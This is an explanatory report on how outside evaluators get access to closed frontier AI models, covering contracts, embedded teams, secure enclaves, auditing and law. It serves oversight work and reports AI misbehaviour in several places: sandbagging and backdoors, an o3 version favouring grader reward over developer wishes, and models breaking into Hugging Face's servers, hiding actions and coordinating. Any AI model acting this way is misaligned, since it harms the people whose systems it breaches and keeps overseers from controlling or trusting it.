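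Two of the three tasks use tiny classifiers with five input values, so their results may not carry over to language models. The probes also learned from labelled examples, but an auditor of a closed model seldom has a list of its known lies. Other methods might achieve more with the same access. "Computing" here means the size of the probe, whereas real evaluators use most of their computing to run the model, sometimes for hours per task. The exact trade-offs between resources are therefore less useful than the general finding that the best mix depends on the question.

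### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer discloses about it, and how long the evaluation lasts. It combines these into three levels and matches them to the standards in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The last column here draws partly on the experiments above.

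| Level | Use of the model | Information | Time | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Prompts before release; versions from during training; a version without refusal training; raw reasoning; filters on or off | System prompt; topics included in and left out of the training data; safeguards and how well they work; brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | All but obvious weaknesses; backdoors; sandbagging |
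| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, log-probabilities, sampling settings and the filters' responses | Also the methods of internal tests, and how the developer sets up tools and sampling | At least 20 business days | Problems that only activations or gradients reveal; causes in the training data |
| AL3 | Also activations, gradients and the filters themselves | Also a detailed breakdown of the training data, and full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Problems that current methods can't find even with full access |

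Even AL1 gives evaluators far more access than a paying customer gets. For example, they can use a version without refusal training to test whether a model that refuses to help with a weapon is capable of helping. Charnock and colleagues think developers could provide AL2 today. As of January 2026, they knew of no closed model that external evaluators had tested with white-box access.

Time is often the scarcest part of access. External evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests but can rarely design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. Full internal reports also help little if evaluators don't have time to read them.

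Charnock and colleagues write that the parts of access do not appear to be substitutable, which seems to contradict Goyal and colleagues. But they also say that log-probabilities can partly make up for a short evaluation, because they give more precise results from fewer samples. More documentation or time cannot replace examining the model's internals in their main example, a backdoor that prompts are very unlikely to trigger. Both papers therefore fit the rule that one part of access can substitute for another when the model's outputs contain the answer.

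The levels are a useful vocabulary, but each bundles many kinds of access. Evaluators who want to detect a known kind of lie need activations, which only AL3 provides, but the results on Llama and Qwen suggest that activations from a single layer would be enough. These evaluators should ask for AL2 plus that layer's activations, which exposes much less of the model than AL3.

### What access costs each side

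Developers worry most about leaking trade secrets. In 2024, researchers used log-probabilities to recover one layer from each of two OpenAI models, and access to activations and gradients makes copying even easier. An evaluator who works for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues respond that employees may be the greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit from their competitors.

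Security is a separate concern, because leaked results can hurt the public as well as the company. A record of which prompts got past a filter would help an attacker, and a dishonest evaluator could directly misuse a version of the model without refusal training. The most ordinary burden is staff time, since someone at the company has to set up the access, supervise it and answer questions, often in the busy weeks before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest naming one person as the contact for evaluators and using standard terms, but don't estimate how much money or how many hours access would take.

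Evaluators also need to protect their tests, which can leak to the developer just as they can through an ordinary API. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argued in a 2025 position paper that effective evaluation of closed models requires mutual privacy, in which the evaluator can't copy the model and the developer can't see the tests.

Most of the technical compromises protect only the developer:

| Arrangement | How it works | Can the developer see the tests? | Main drawback |
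| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted interface | Evaluators run white-box methods remotely, and the weights stay on the developer's servers | Yes | Some combinations of results would let evaluators reconstruct the weights |
| Mock model | Evaluators write their tests on a stand-in with the same structure, then submit the code to run on the real model | Yes, when the code arrives | Evaluators can't easily follow up on surprises |
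| Secure room | Evaluators work at the developer's offices with full access | Usually | Travel, supervision and dependence on the host |
| Secure enclave | Protected hardware runs the model and the tests together and releases only agreed results | No, if it works as intended | Slow for large models, and all parties must be online at once |

Casper and colleagues call the restricted interface "de facto white-box" access, because evaluators can run any white-box method but cannot copy the weights. They note that a developer may sometimes have good reason to refuse a request, for example if the results would reveal the weights, and they propose a process for settling such disputes. As an example for secure rooms, they cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors examine nuclear facilities on site.

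Another option is zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that a particular model produced a result without revealing the model. This would address swapped answers directly, because the evaluator wouldn't need to look for traces of a swap in the hidden layers. Charnock and colleagues warn that such privacy tools need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for very large models.

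Until enclaves are practical, evaluators can at least save some of their tests for the last day, as they would with an ordinary API.

### When an open-weight model can stand in for a closed one

Evaluators who can't get deep access to a closed model can study an open-weight one instead. This works well for developing methods. If a technique can't find a secret that researchers planted in Llama, evaluators have little reason to expect it to work on a closed model.

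Open-weight models are also a good source of hypotheses about closed ones. Casper and colleagues report that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using white-box methods on open models, then tried them on the closed models. The evidence about the closed models came from those trials, which needed only an API. If such an attack fails, however, the closed model may still have the weakness, because a filter may have blocked the attempt.

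Inferring how a closed model behaves from results on open models is riskier when nobody can check the inference on the closed model. It is most plausible when the effect appears in several open families with different developers and training data, and doesn't weaken as the models get larger. Even then, it supports only a general claim such as "models trained this way tend to do this", not a figure for a particular closed model.

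Results from one model can transfer poorly to another, even among open models. With text alone and mid-sized probes, lie detection scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. In the experiment with planted behaviours, all the main models came from the same Llama model, yet the success rate ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending on how they were trained. A closed model differs from any open one in both training and size.

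Testing an open-weight model can't show that a closed one is safe. The best closed models are some months ahead of the best open-weight ones, so a dangerous ability may appear in them first. A study of downloaded weights also reveals nothing about a company's filters, hidden prompts or monitoring.

The research on access has the same weakness, because Taylor, Sheshadri, Goyal and their colleagues all ran their main language-model experiments on open-weight models, most of which are far behind the frontier in late 2026. Nobody has published a comparable experiment that varies access to a current closed frontier model, so the recommendations below are starting points for a negotiation.

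### Matching the question to the access

For each question, the table gives the least access that could produce a useful answer. Evaluators who need to rule out a problem, not just find an example of it, should ask for more access.

| Audit question | Minimum access | What stays uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can the product be made to give a certain harmful answer? | Ordinary API | If no attempt works, others still might |
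| Does the product treat two groups differently? | Ordinary API and enough queries, about 10,000 for a standard error of 0.01 | Why it does so |
| Does the model refuse, or does a filter stop it? | AL1, with filters on and off | Whether other prompts would get past both |
| What could the model do if its safeguards failed? | AL1, with a version without refusal training | Abilities the model hides or that prompts don't bring out |
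| Is the model hiding a dangerous ability? | Fine-tuning, as in AL2, with at least one correct example of each task | Whether any improvement comes from sandbagging or from ordinary learning |
| Is the developer reporting the model's real answers? | Raw scores for crude swaps; hidden layers near both ends for careful ones | Whether the developer has faked the internal values too |
| Is this reply a known kind of lie? | The hidden layer nearest the output; for some models, log-probabilities and thousands of labelled examples | New kinds of lies |
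| Does the model have a hidden objective? | Control of the raw prompt; preferably also the training data and weights | A great deal, even with full access |
| What in the training caused a behaviour? | Training data and records of the training | Whether the suspected cause is the real one, unless someone retrains the model without it |
| Were the developer's own safety tests sound? | Full internal reports and transcripts, as in AL3 | Tests the developer didn't run or didn't disclose |

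## Arranging an outside evaluation of a closed model

An outside evaluation of a closed model starts with a contract, because the evaluator needs access that only the developer can give. The two sides settle who will do the work and who will pay, then what the evaluators may see and for how long, and finally the terms for publication and redactions. Evaluators should ask about publication and redactions at the start, because once they have hired staff they can't easily withdraw over a clause about publishing.

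### Ordinary pre-release testing

For several years, developers have let outside testers try new models shortly before release. Some testers are government bodies. OpenAI has voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Others are companies or nonprofits, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which measures what AI agents can do, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks.

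OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains the company's usual terms and includes excerpts from its contracts. OpenAI offers to pay all its testers, in money or API credits, though some decline. It says payment never depends on the results. By default, testers get models that OpenAI intends to release. If a test requires more, they may also get the raw chain of thought or a version that answers harmful requests.

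Under the excerpted contract terms, testers may publish for research purposes only after OpenAI has approved the text in writing. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the tester's own work based on them, and the terms of the contract. A tester who signed this contract could find a serious flaw, fail to get permission to publish it, and have no right to explain which clause prevented publication.

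Another, much looser excerpt lets researchers publish non-commercial work on publicly released versions without approval, and ends most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets. Evaluators can ask for this wording and point out that OpenAI has already used it.

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 followed the strict pattern. METR could use the final model, its raw chain of thought and a "railfree" version through an API, and OpenAI answered a questionnaire about the model. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its published summary that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it.

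Outsiders can also review a developer's tests instead of running their own. Before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model for harmful uses to find out how dangerous it could become. Few outside groups have the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to examine its methods and results. It changed part of the procedure in response to their suggestions and published its reasons for rejecting others. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) similarly reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptably low.

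Developers will want to know how an evaluator protects secrets. METR assigns information to six levels of confidentiality under a public policy that other groups could adapt (METR, 2026). Such precautions don't prevent every breach. In August 2026, METR reported that attackers had stolen one of its API keys. The key gave access only to public models.

The tests themselves can also cause harm. OpenAI disclosed that its models had accessed the public internet during cybersecurity tests by the UK institute and by Irregular, a testing company, while some of the models' safeguards were off. The institute had allowed internet access, but Irregular had meant to keep its tests isolated. A contract should therefore specify which networks the model may reach, who monitors it, and who is liable if it reaches any others.

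### From Amodei's pledge to the first embedded teams

Pre-release tests reveal little about how a company trains a model or uses it internally. The risk of internal use became widely known in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. He promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI said days after the essay that evaluators should have editorial independence.

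On 18 September, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Anthropic would pay for Accenture's work directly.

The same day, more than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on the minimum conditions for such work. They wanted evaluators that frontier AI companies don't own or govern, that do no other significant business with those companies, and whose pay doesn't depend on what they find. They also wanted evaluators to have broad access, control over their own findings and protection from retaliation. By mid-October the letter had more than 200 signatures.

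In late September, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document includes independent evaluation as one of four safety measures but has no rules for carrying it out. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", so an evaluator can quote it in negotiations but can't enforce it.

In private, Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for more control than their public statements suggested. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at more than one laboratory at a time. One of the people said that by 8 October, Anthropic had softened its position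 in talks with some evaluators.

Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only confidential information removed from reports, not the right to approve their full text, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

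The sources are anonymous, but their account is plausible. OpenAI's contract excerpts from 2025 required written approval before publication. The public promises of September departed from that practice, but a demand for editorial control in early October would have been consistent with it.

### The terms that the three companies offered

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems. METR is on the highest of three levels that Anthropic is developing, which Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes:

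| Level at Anthropic | Access | Right to publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third | Close to that of an employee | Similar to the second level |

SecureBio is on the first level. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights afterwards. Faculty's partnership was still at an early stage in October, and Anthropic was also talking to Hugging Face.

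OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has a separate agreement with each of four organisations, instead of levels:

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
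| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

OpenAI's agreement with METR covers versions of the model produced during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results, and records of what the model did during that training. A broader study of OpenAI's monitoring is planned, but METR and OpenAI have yet to agree on its scope. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their first project with a second in early 2027, which would last about eight weeks and involve deeper access.

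Google DeepMind's most distinctive arrangement uses a secure enclave. In a pilot announced on 27 August, Google put an encrypted copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on protected hardware in its own cloud, and outside evaluators sent encrypted prompts to it. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain that the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the prompts.

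Two organisations ran tests this way. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, used unpublished questions from a public safety benchmark, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the two sides came to trust code that each partly hid from the other. They split the code into pieces and let the hidden pieces call only approved functions, none of which could reach the network. This let an evaluator approve code without reading all of it, knowing that it couldn't send the prompts out.

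The pilot fell short of this design because some of Google's code was too hard to convert, and AVERI had to accept it uninspected. Google's own services also produced and checked the proof that the hardware was running the agreed code. The technical report gives the loss of speed as under 5%, based on Nvidia's measurements of the chip, and attributes most of the cost to legal agreements and code review. The pilot's model fitted on one chip, whereas the largest models need many.

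The Google pilot protects the test questions better than either embedded programme. But it doesn't let evaluators observe training, internal use or staff, so it can't replace an embedded team, though a developer could offer both.

### Who chooses the evaluator

The developer chose the evaluators in all three cases. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who runs Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has a downside. An organisation that embarrasses one company may not get an invitation from the next.

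Anthropic has published criteria for choosing outside evaluators. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists them as expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Expertise includes recognising when a test has failed, for example because the model is only pretending to be well behaved. The criteria make it easier to criticise a choice, although Anthropic still decides who meets them.

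Accenture would fail the researchers' condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the company they evaluate. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. By September 2026, Accenture was the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Accenture also sells Claude projects to its own clients, so it could lose business if its evaluators reported that Claude is unsafe. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports, which is true but doesn't address the conflict.

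METR has no comparable commercial interest, but critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. That policy addresses financial dependence, but no funding rule can exclude friendships or shared views. Such ties are common in a small field. AVERI's director, Miles Brundage, for example, used to lead policy research at OpenAI.

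OpenAI's choice of evaluators has drawn less criticism than its terms. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi approves of all four organisations but thinks Goodfire's project looks like contract work, since OpenAI's own researchers are its main audience. The article also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can often approve the individual members of an assessor's team. A developer has a legitimate reason to check people who will see its secrets, so evaluators could accept a security check but insist on a reason for each rejection.

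METR works both inside Anthropic and on OpenAI's models, which makes some companies fear leaks. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, METR keeps the embedded team's work secret even from its own researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Banning evaluators from serving two companies at once would protect trade secrets better, but few organisations are qualified, and a ban would stop them from comparing companies' practices.

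### Who pays

Anthropic's expected investment in the Accenture project is $1 billion over five years, an average of $200 million a year. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. A developer can therefore pay for far more evaluation than donors currently do. Anthropic agrees that direct payment is a poor long-term solution and wants the money to eventually come from governments or a pooled fund.

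Even when an evaluator's pay doesn't depend on its findings, the hope of another contract can influence them. Accenture has a particularly strong reason to want the work to continue, because it expects to invest at least $1 billion of its own money.

METR avoids direct payment from AI companies by relying on donations, but it accepts free model access and tokens from them, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners. AVERI has a similar rule and took no payment for the Google pilot, though it accepts API credits from several developers, including Google DeepMind. Credits are worth much less than a consulting contract, but an evaluator that couldn't afford its experiments without them would still depend on the companies.

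Brundage has suggested a rule under which companies pay for audits but don't choose the auditor. He has also raised the option of pooled industry money. Developers and philanthropies already set up a small pool, the AI Safety Fund, in late 2023. It has a little over $10 million, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. That is about 1% of what Anthropic expects to spend with Accenture, and the fund pays for safety research in general.

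Until a larger pool exists, evaluators can at least publish how much they received from the developer in money and credits, and what other business they do with it.

### What evaluators can see, and for how long

At Anthropic, METR's team can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Anthropic withholds the architecture because METR also works with competitors, but says it will generally try to share parts of it when there is a strong reason. Employees may otherwise talk to METR as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk.

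Conversations are more restricted at OpenAI, where Apollo can talk freely only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx added that interviews matter because employees tell evaluators what they are missing.

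OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. OpenAI says it is giving assessors some of the most sensitive tools and models that its researchers use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of resources, which includes source code and training data.

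This is much more access than ordinary testers get, but it is not what Altman promised in September. An employee can usually speak to colleagues without permission and read what they write to each other. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's project is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. OpenAI had also recently dismissed three safety researchers, reportedly over how they shared information with outside collaborators. The dismissals may make other employees more cautious with evaluators.

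METR's earlier work at OpenAI shows why the scope of an evaluation needs care. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigated how the models had behaved. On 29 July, they had agreed a scope with OpenAI that excluded how the behaviour arose in training. The investigation was planned for two days but took six, spread over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had noticed gaps. In September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI in a letter whether it had restricted the investigators' access to information. An evaluator can prepare for incomplete records by requesting an inventory before arriving and by including in the contract a right to more time if records are missing.

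A model's behaviour can change during training. MINT Research recounts that Apollo tested several versions of OpenAI's o3 from one training run. In a scenario about breaking a promise, a late version favoured whatever its grader would reward over the developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. Testing only the finished model would have missed this trend. Apollo therefore wants outsiders to examine versions from during training, then the training data, and finally how the developer responded to warning signs. It expects this to delay releases less than pre-release tests do, because the work can go on while the model trains.

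Some doubt that small teams can achieve much even with full access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place in large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams with decades of established procedure. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time just keeping up with documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in the same article, welcomes the arrangement because companies rarely offer such access voluntarily.

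Finding a problem takes far fewer people than ruling one out. In three weeks, one METR employee and one Redwood employee found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents. Six people can do similar work on a few questions, which the contract should let the evaluators choose. If they report no problem in an area they had no time to examine, that is not evidence that the area is safe.

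### Who may publish, and what the developer may remove

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports on its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. These terms are far better for the evaluator than those of ordinary pre-release testing.

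Apollo Research will publish the methods and conclusions of its evaluation work at OpenAI, including which questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even if it is the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits it worked under.

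Apollo also can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that the team ignored an alarm during training, Apollo could look for the alarm in the records, if it had access to them. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limits the conclusions.

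The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, and probably protects Apollo from publishing them. But it gives OpenAI advance notice of what employees have said, which could discourage them from speaking. METR's proposal of 14 October, by contrast, included private interviews with staff.

When the evidence about risk is also a trade secret, a company's right to redact can come close to a veto over publication. In early November, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but redactions kept it from publishing more detailed estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other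 companies how to speed up too; ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries his defence in full. He also said that the project began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it, so it is not a test of the October terms.

One partial solution is to write two reports. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR first gave each participating company a private report. It then wrote the public version, disclosing only the non-public information that the companies had approved. A company's board can learn everything from this process, but the company still controls which non-public information reaches the public.

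The Google pilot disclosed the least. AVERI gave its results to Google in a confidential report, and the partners published only the method. This was reasonable for a trial of new technology, but it meant outsiders learned nothing about Gemini's safety from the pilot.

The developer's review of the report also needs a deadline. Without one, a developer with no veto can still delay a report until the model it covers is out of date. A contract could give the developer, say, 30 days to request redactions, after which the evaluator may publish.

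### A proposal for professional auditing

Most of these problems also arise in financial auditing, where companies have long paid to have their own accounts examined. Eight months before Amodei's pledge, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) set out a system for auditing AI that drew on financial auditing and other industries. Many of its 48 authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including AVERI, METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they have both experience of auditing and an interest in its growth.

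They define four assurance levels, which describe how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusions:

| Level | What it involves | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | The best of what outside evaluators did as of January 2026 | Baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a view of the whole company | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
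| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and a wider range of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2, because METR can examine the company's practices as well as its models. OpenAI's four projects each cover a narrower subject, and none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

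Brundage and colleagues go further than any of the companies on how auditors are selected and paid. They want auditors to disclose all financial relationships and to observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry, in either direction. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and waiting periods, but terms differ considerably among its four assessors, as they do among Anthropic's three levels.

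They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of US listed companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Nobody currently has this power over AI evaluators, so an evaluator that does careless work risks only its reputation.

Developers would keep the right to correct factual errors before publication, but not to influence the conclusions. Audit results would lapse automatically when the facts behind them changed. An evaluator can adopt both rules without waiting for a new institution, for example by listing in the report the model versions and safeguards its conclusions cover.

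### What the law requires

In early December 2026, evaluators have few legal rights to access:

| Text | Status | Outside evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | In force | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, but may do so themselves |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; binding commitments for companies that sign | Signatories must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time |
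| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but need not use any |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Requires published safety frameworks and incident reports, but no audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed on 6 July 2026 | Annual independent audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Proposed | No legal force |

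The EU's Code is the most useful of these for someone negotiating now. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must involve outside evaluators, except in some cases, such as when they can't find a qualified one. But the Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, as Charnock and colleagues point out, so the company and the evaluator still have to agree on what it means.

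Illinois will be the first state to require audits. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to commission an independent audit of their compliance each year and publish a summary. A compliance audit checks whether a company does what it is supposed to do, not whether its models are safe. Developers will still commission the audits themselves, so the disputes about selection and payment will continue after 2028.

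The Trump administration has a framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models, but it told a group of companies that it would not publish the framework, according to people who spoke to Semafor. Companies outside that group may not volunteer because they know too little about the framework, and outside evaluators can't cite it in their negotiations for the same reason.

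## Judging a published outside evaluation

The terms of an evaluation limit what its findings can show. But the conclusions may read much the same whether the evaluators spent three months with a company's records or two days with a selection the company made, so readers have to check the terms themselves.

### Six questions for a reader

Several groups have drawn up standards for what evaluators should report. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. In 2025, Staufer and colleagues proposed "audit cards", standard summaries of who the auditors were, what they examined, what access they had and who reviewed their work. Canada's innovation department, ISED, published the guidance *What information should AI evaluators share?* as part of a series by an international network of government AI bodies.

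These standards are written for evaluators, but readers can turn them into questions:

| Question | What to look for |
| --- | --- |
| Who set the scope? | The questions and dates covered, who chose them, and what they left out |
| Who paid? | Fees, free credits, other business with the developer, job offers |
| What did the evaluators see? | The model version, settings and filters; who selected the records |
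| For how long? | Working days, compared with the amount of material |
| What did the developer remove? | Whether the conclusions depend on it |
| Who else could repeat the work? | Whether others can get the same model, tests and data |

Scope includes the kind of use that a test represents. ISED contrasts a test that asks a model a question once with one that rephrases the same question hundreds of times to get a forbidden answer. A model can do well on the first test and badly on the second, so a reported refusal means little until the reader knows how hard the evaluators tried.

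Some gaps in a published evaluation are legitimate. ISED recommends withholding details of attacks that got past a model's safeguards, part of any test set that developers might train on, and dangerous material such as questions about making weapons. Evaluators can still describe how they built and checked the withheld material, and can share more detail with governments or the developer than with the public. Developers make redactions to protect trade secrets, a reason ISED does not list, and readers should judge those redactions separately.

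An evaluation that reports a score should also report a margin of error. In ISED's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. A second model with 87 correct answers may therefore be no better. But overlapping intervals are only a rough guide. If both models answered the same questions, comparing them question by question can reveal a real difference even when their intervals overlap.

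ISED also wants evaluators to say how far people checked any results an AI model produced. This has become important because evaluators now use AI to read more material than they could read themselves, as the first case below shows.

### The investigation at OpenAI

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, OpenAI let three outsiders investigate how the models had behaved: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out their findings and the terms they worked under.

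On 28 July, the day before the two sides agreed on the scope, METR had published its own view of what such an investigation should answer. Readers can compare the two. Six of the seven agreed questions resemble ones that METR had proposed:

- which models took part
- what instructions they had
- what they did
- how they reasoned
- whether they hid their actions
- whether they worked together

OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test the models were taking had contributed to their behaviour.

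The investigation left out three of METR's topics: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the models would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the company's own investigation and planned repairs. Their findings are therefore evidence of what the models did in July, but little evidence of whether something similar could happen again.

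OpenAI also chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records came from 7 July or later. OpenAI itself reported that related behaviour had begun in training in May and that the models continued to compromise its systems after 13 July. The end date has some outside support, because Hugging Face also reported cutting off the models' access that day.

The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free API credits. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. OpenAI gave them about 1.2 million entries from the main channel the models had used to communicate, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the raw chain of thought. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated.

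The outside evaluators therefore depended on OpenAI to select the records. For the first two visits, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a selection can show how an attack worked, but not what share of the models joined it, because it leaves out models that did nothing suspicious. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any use of the main channel.

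Wijk and colleagues tested how complete this larger set was. They picked 100 messages at random from the channel and looked for the transcript of the model that had written each one. They concluded that the models in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. If they traced all 100 messages, the true share is at least about 97%, with 95% confidence. If they failed to trace two, that bound falls to about 94%. However, the messages also came from OpenAI, so this check couldn't detect activity missing from both sets of records. The team also found that the models had communicated elsewhere, though probably much less.

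OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public, except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some background on how the main model was trained and used. The investigators say it removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. They also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on it.

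Mother Jones objected that the team initially had only two days and delegated much of its analysis to AI agents, and concluded that this was "not exactly a complete study". The investigators had disclosed both facts. They mainly used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Its filters hindered the work at first, as closed models' filters had for Hugging Face, until OpenAI switched them off. One AI agent missed a large amount of data when drafting a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Greenblatt later wrote on X that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

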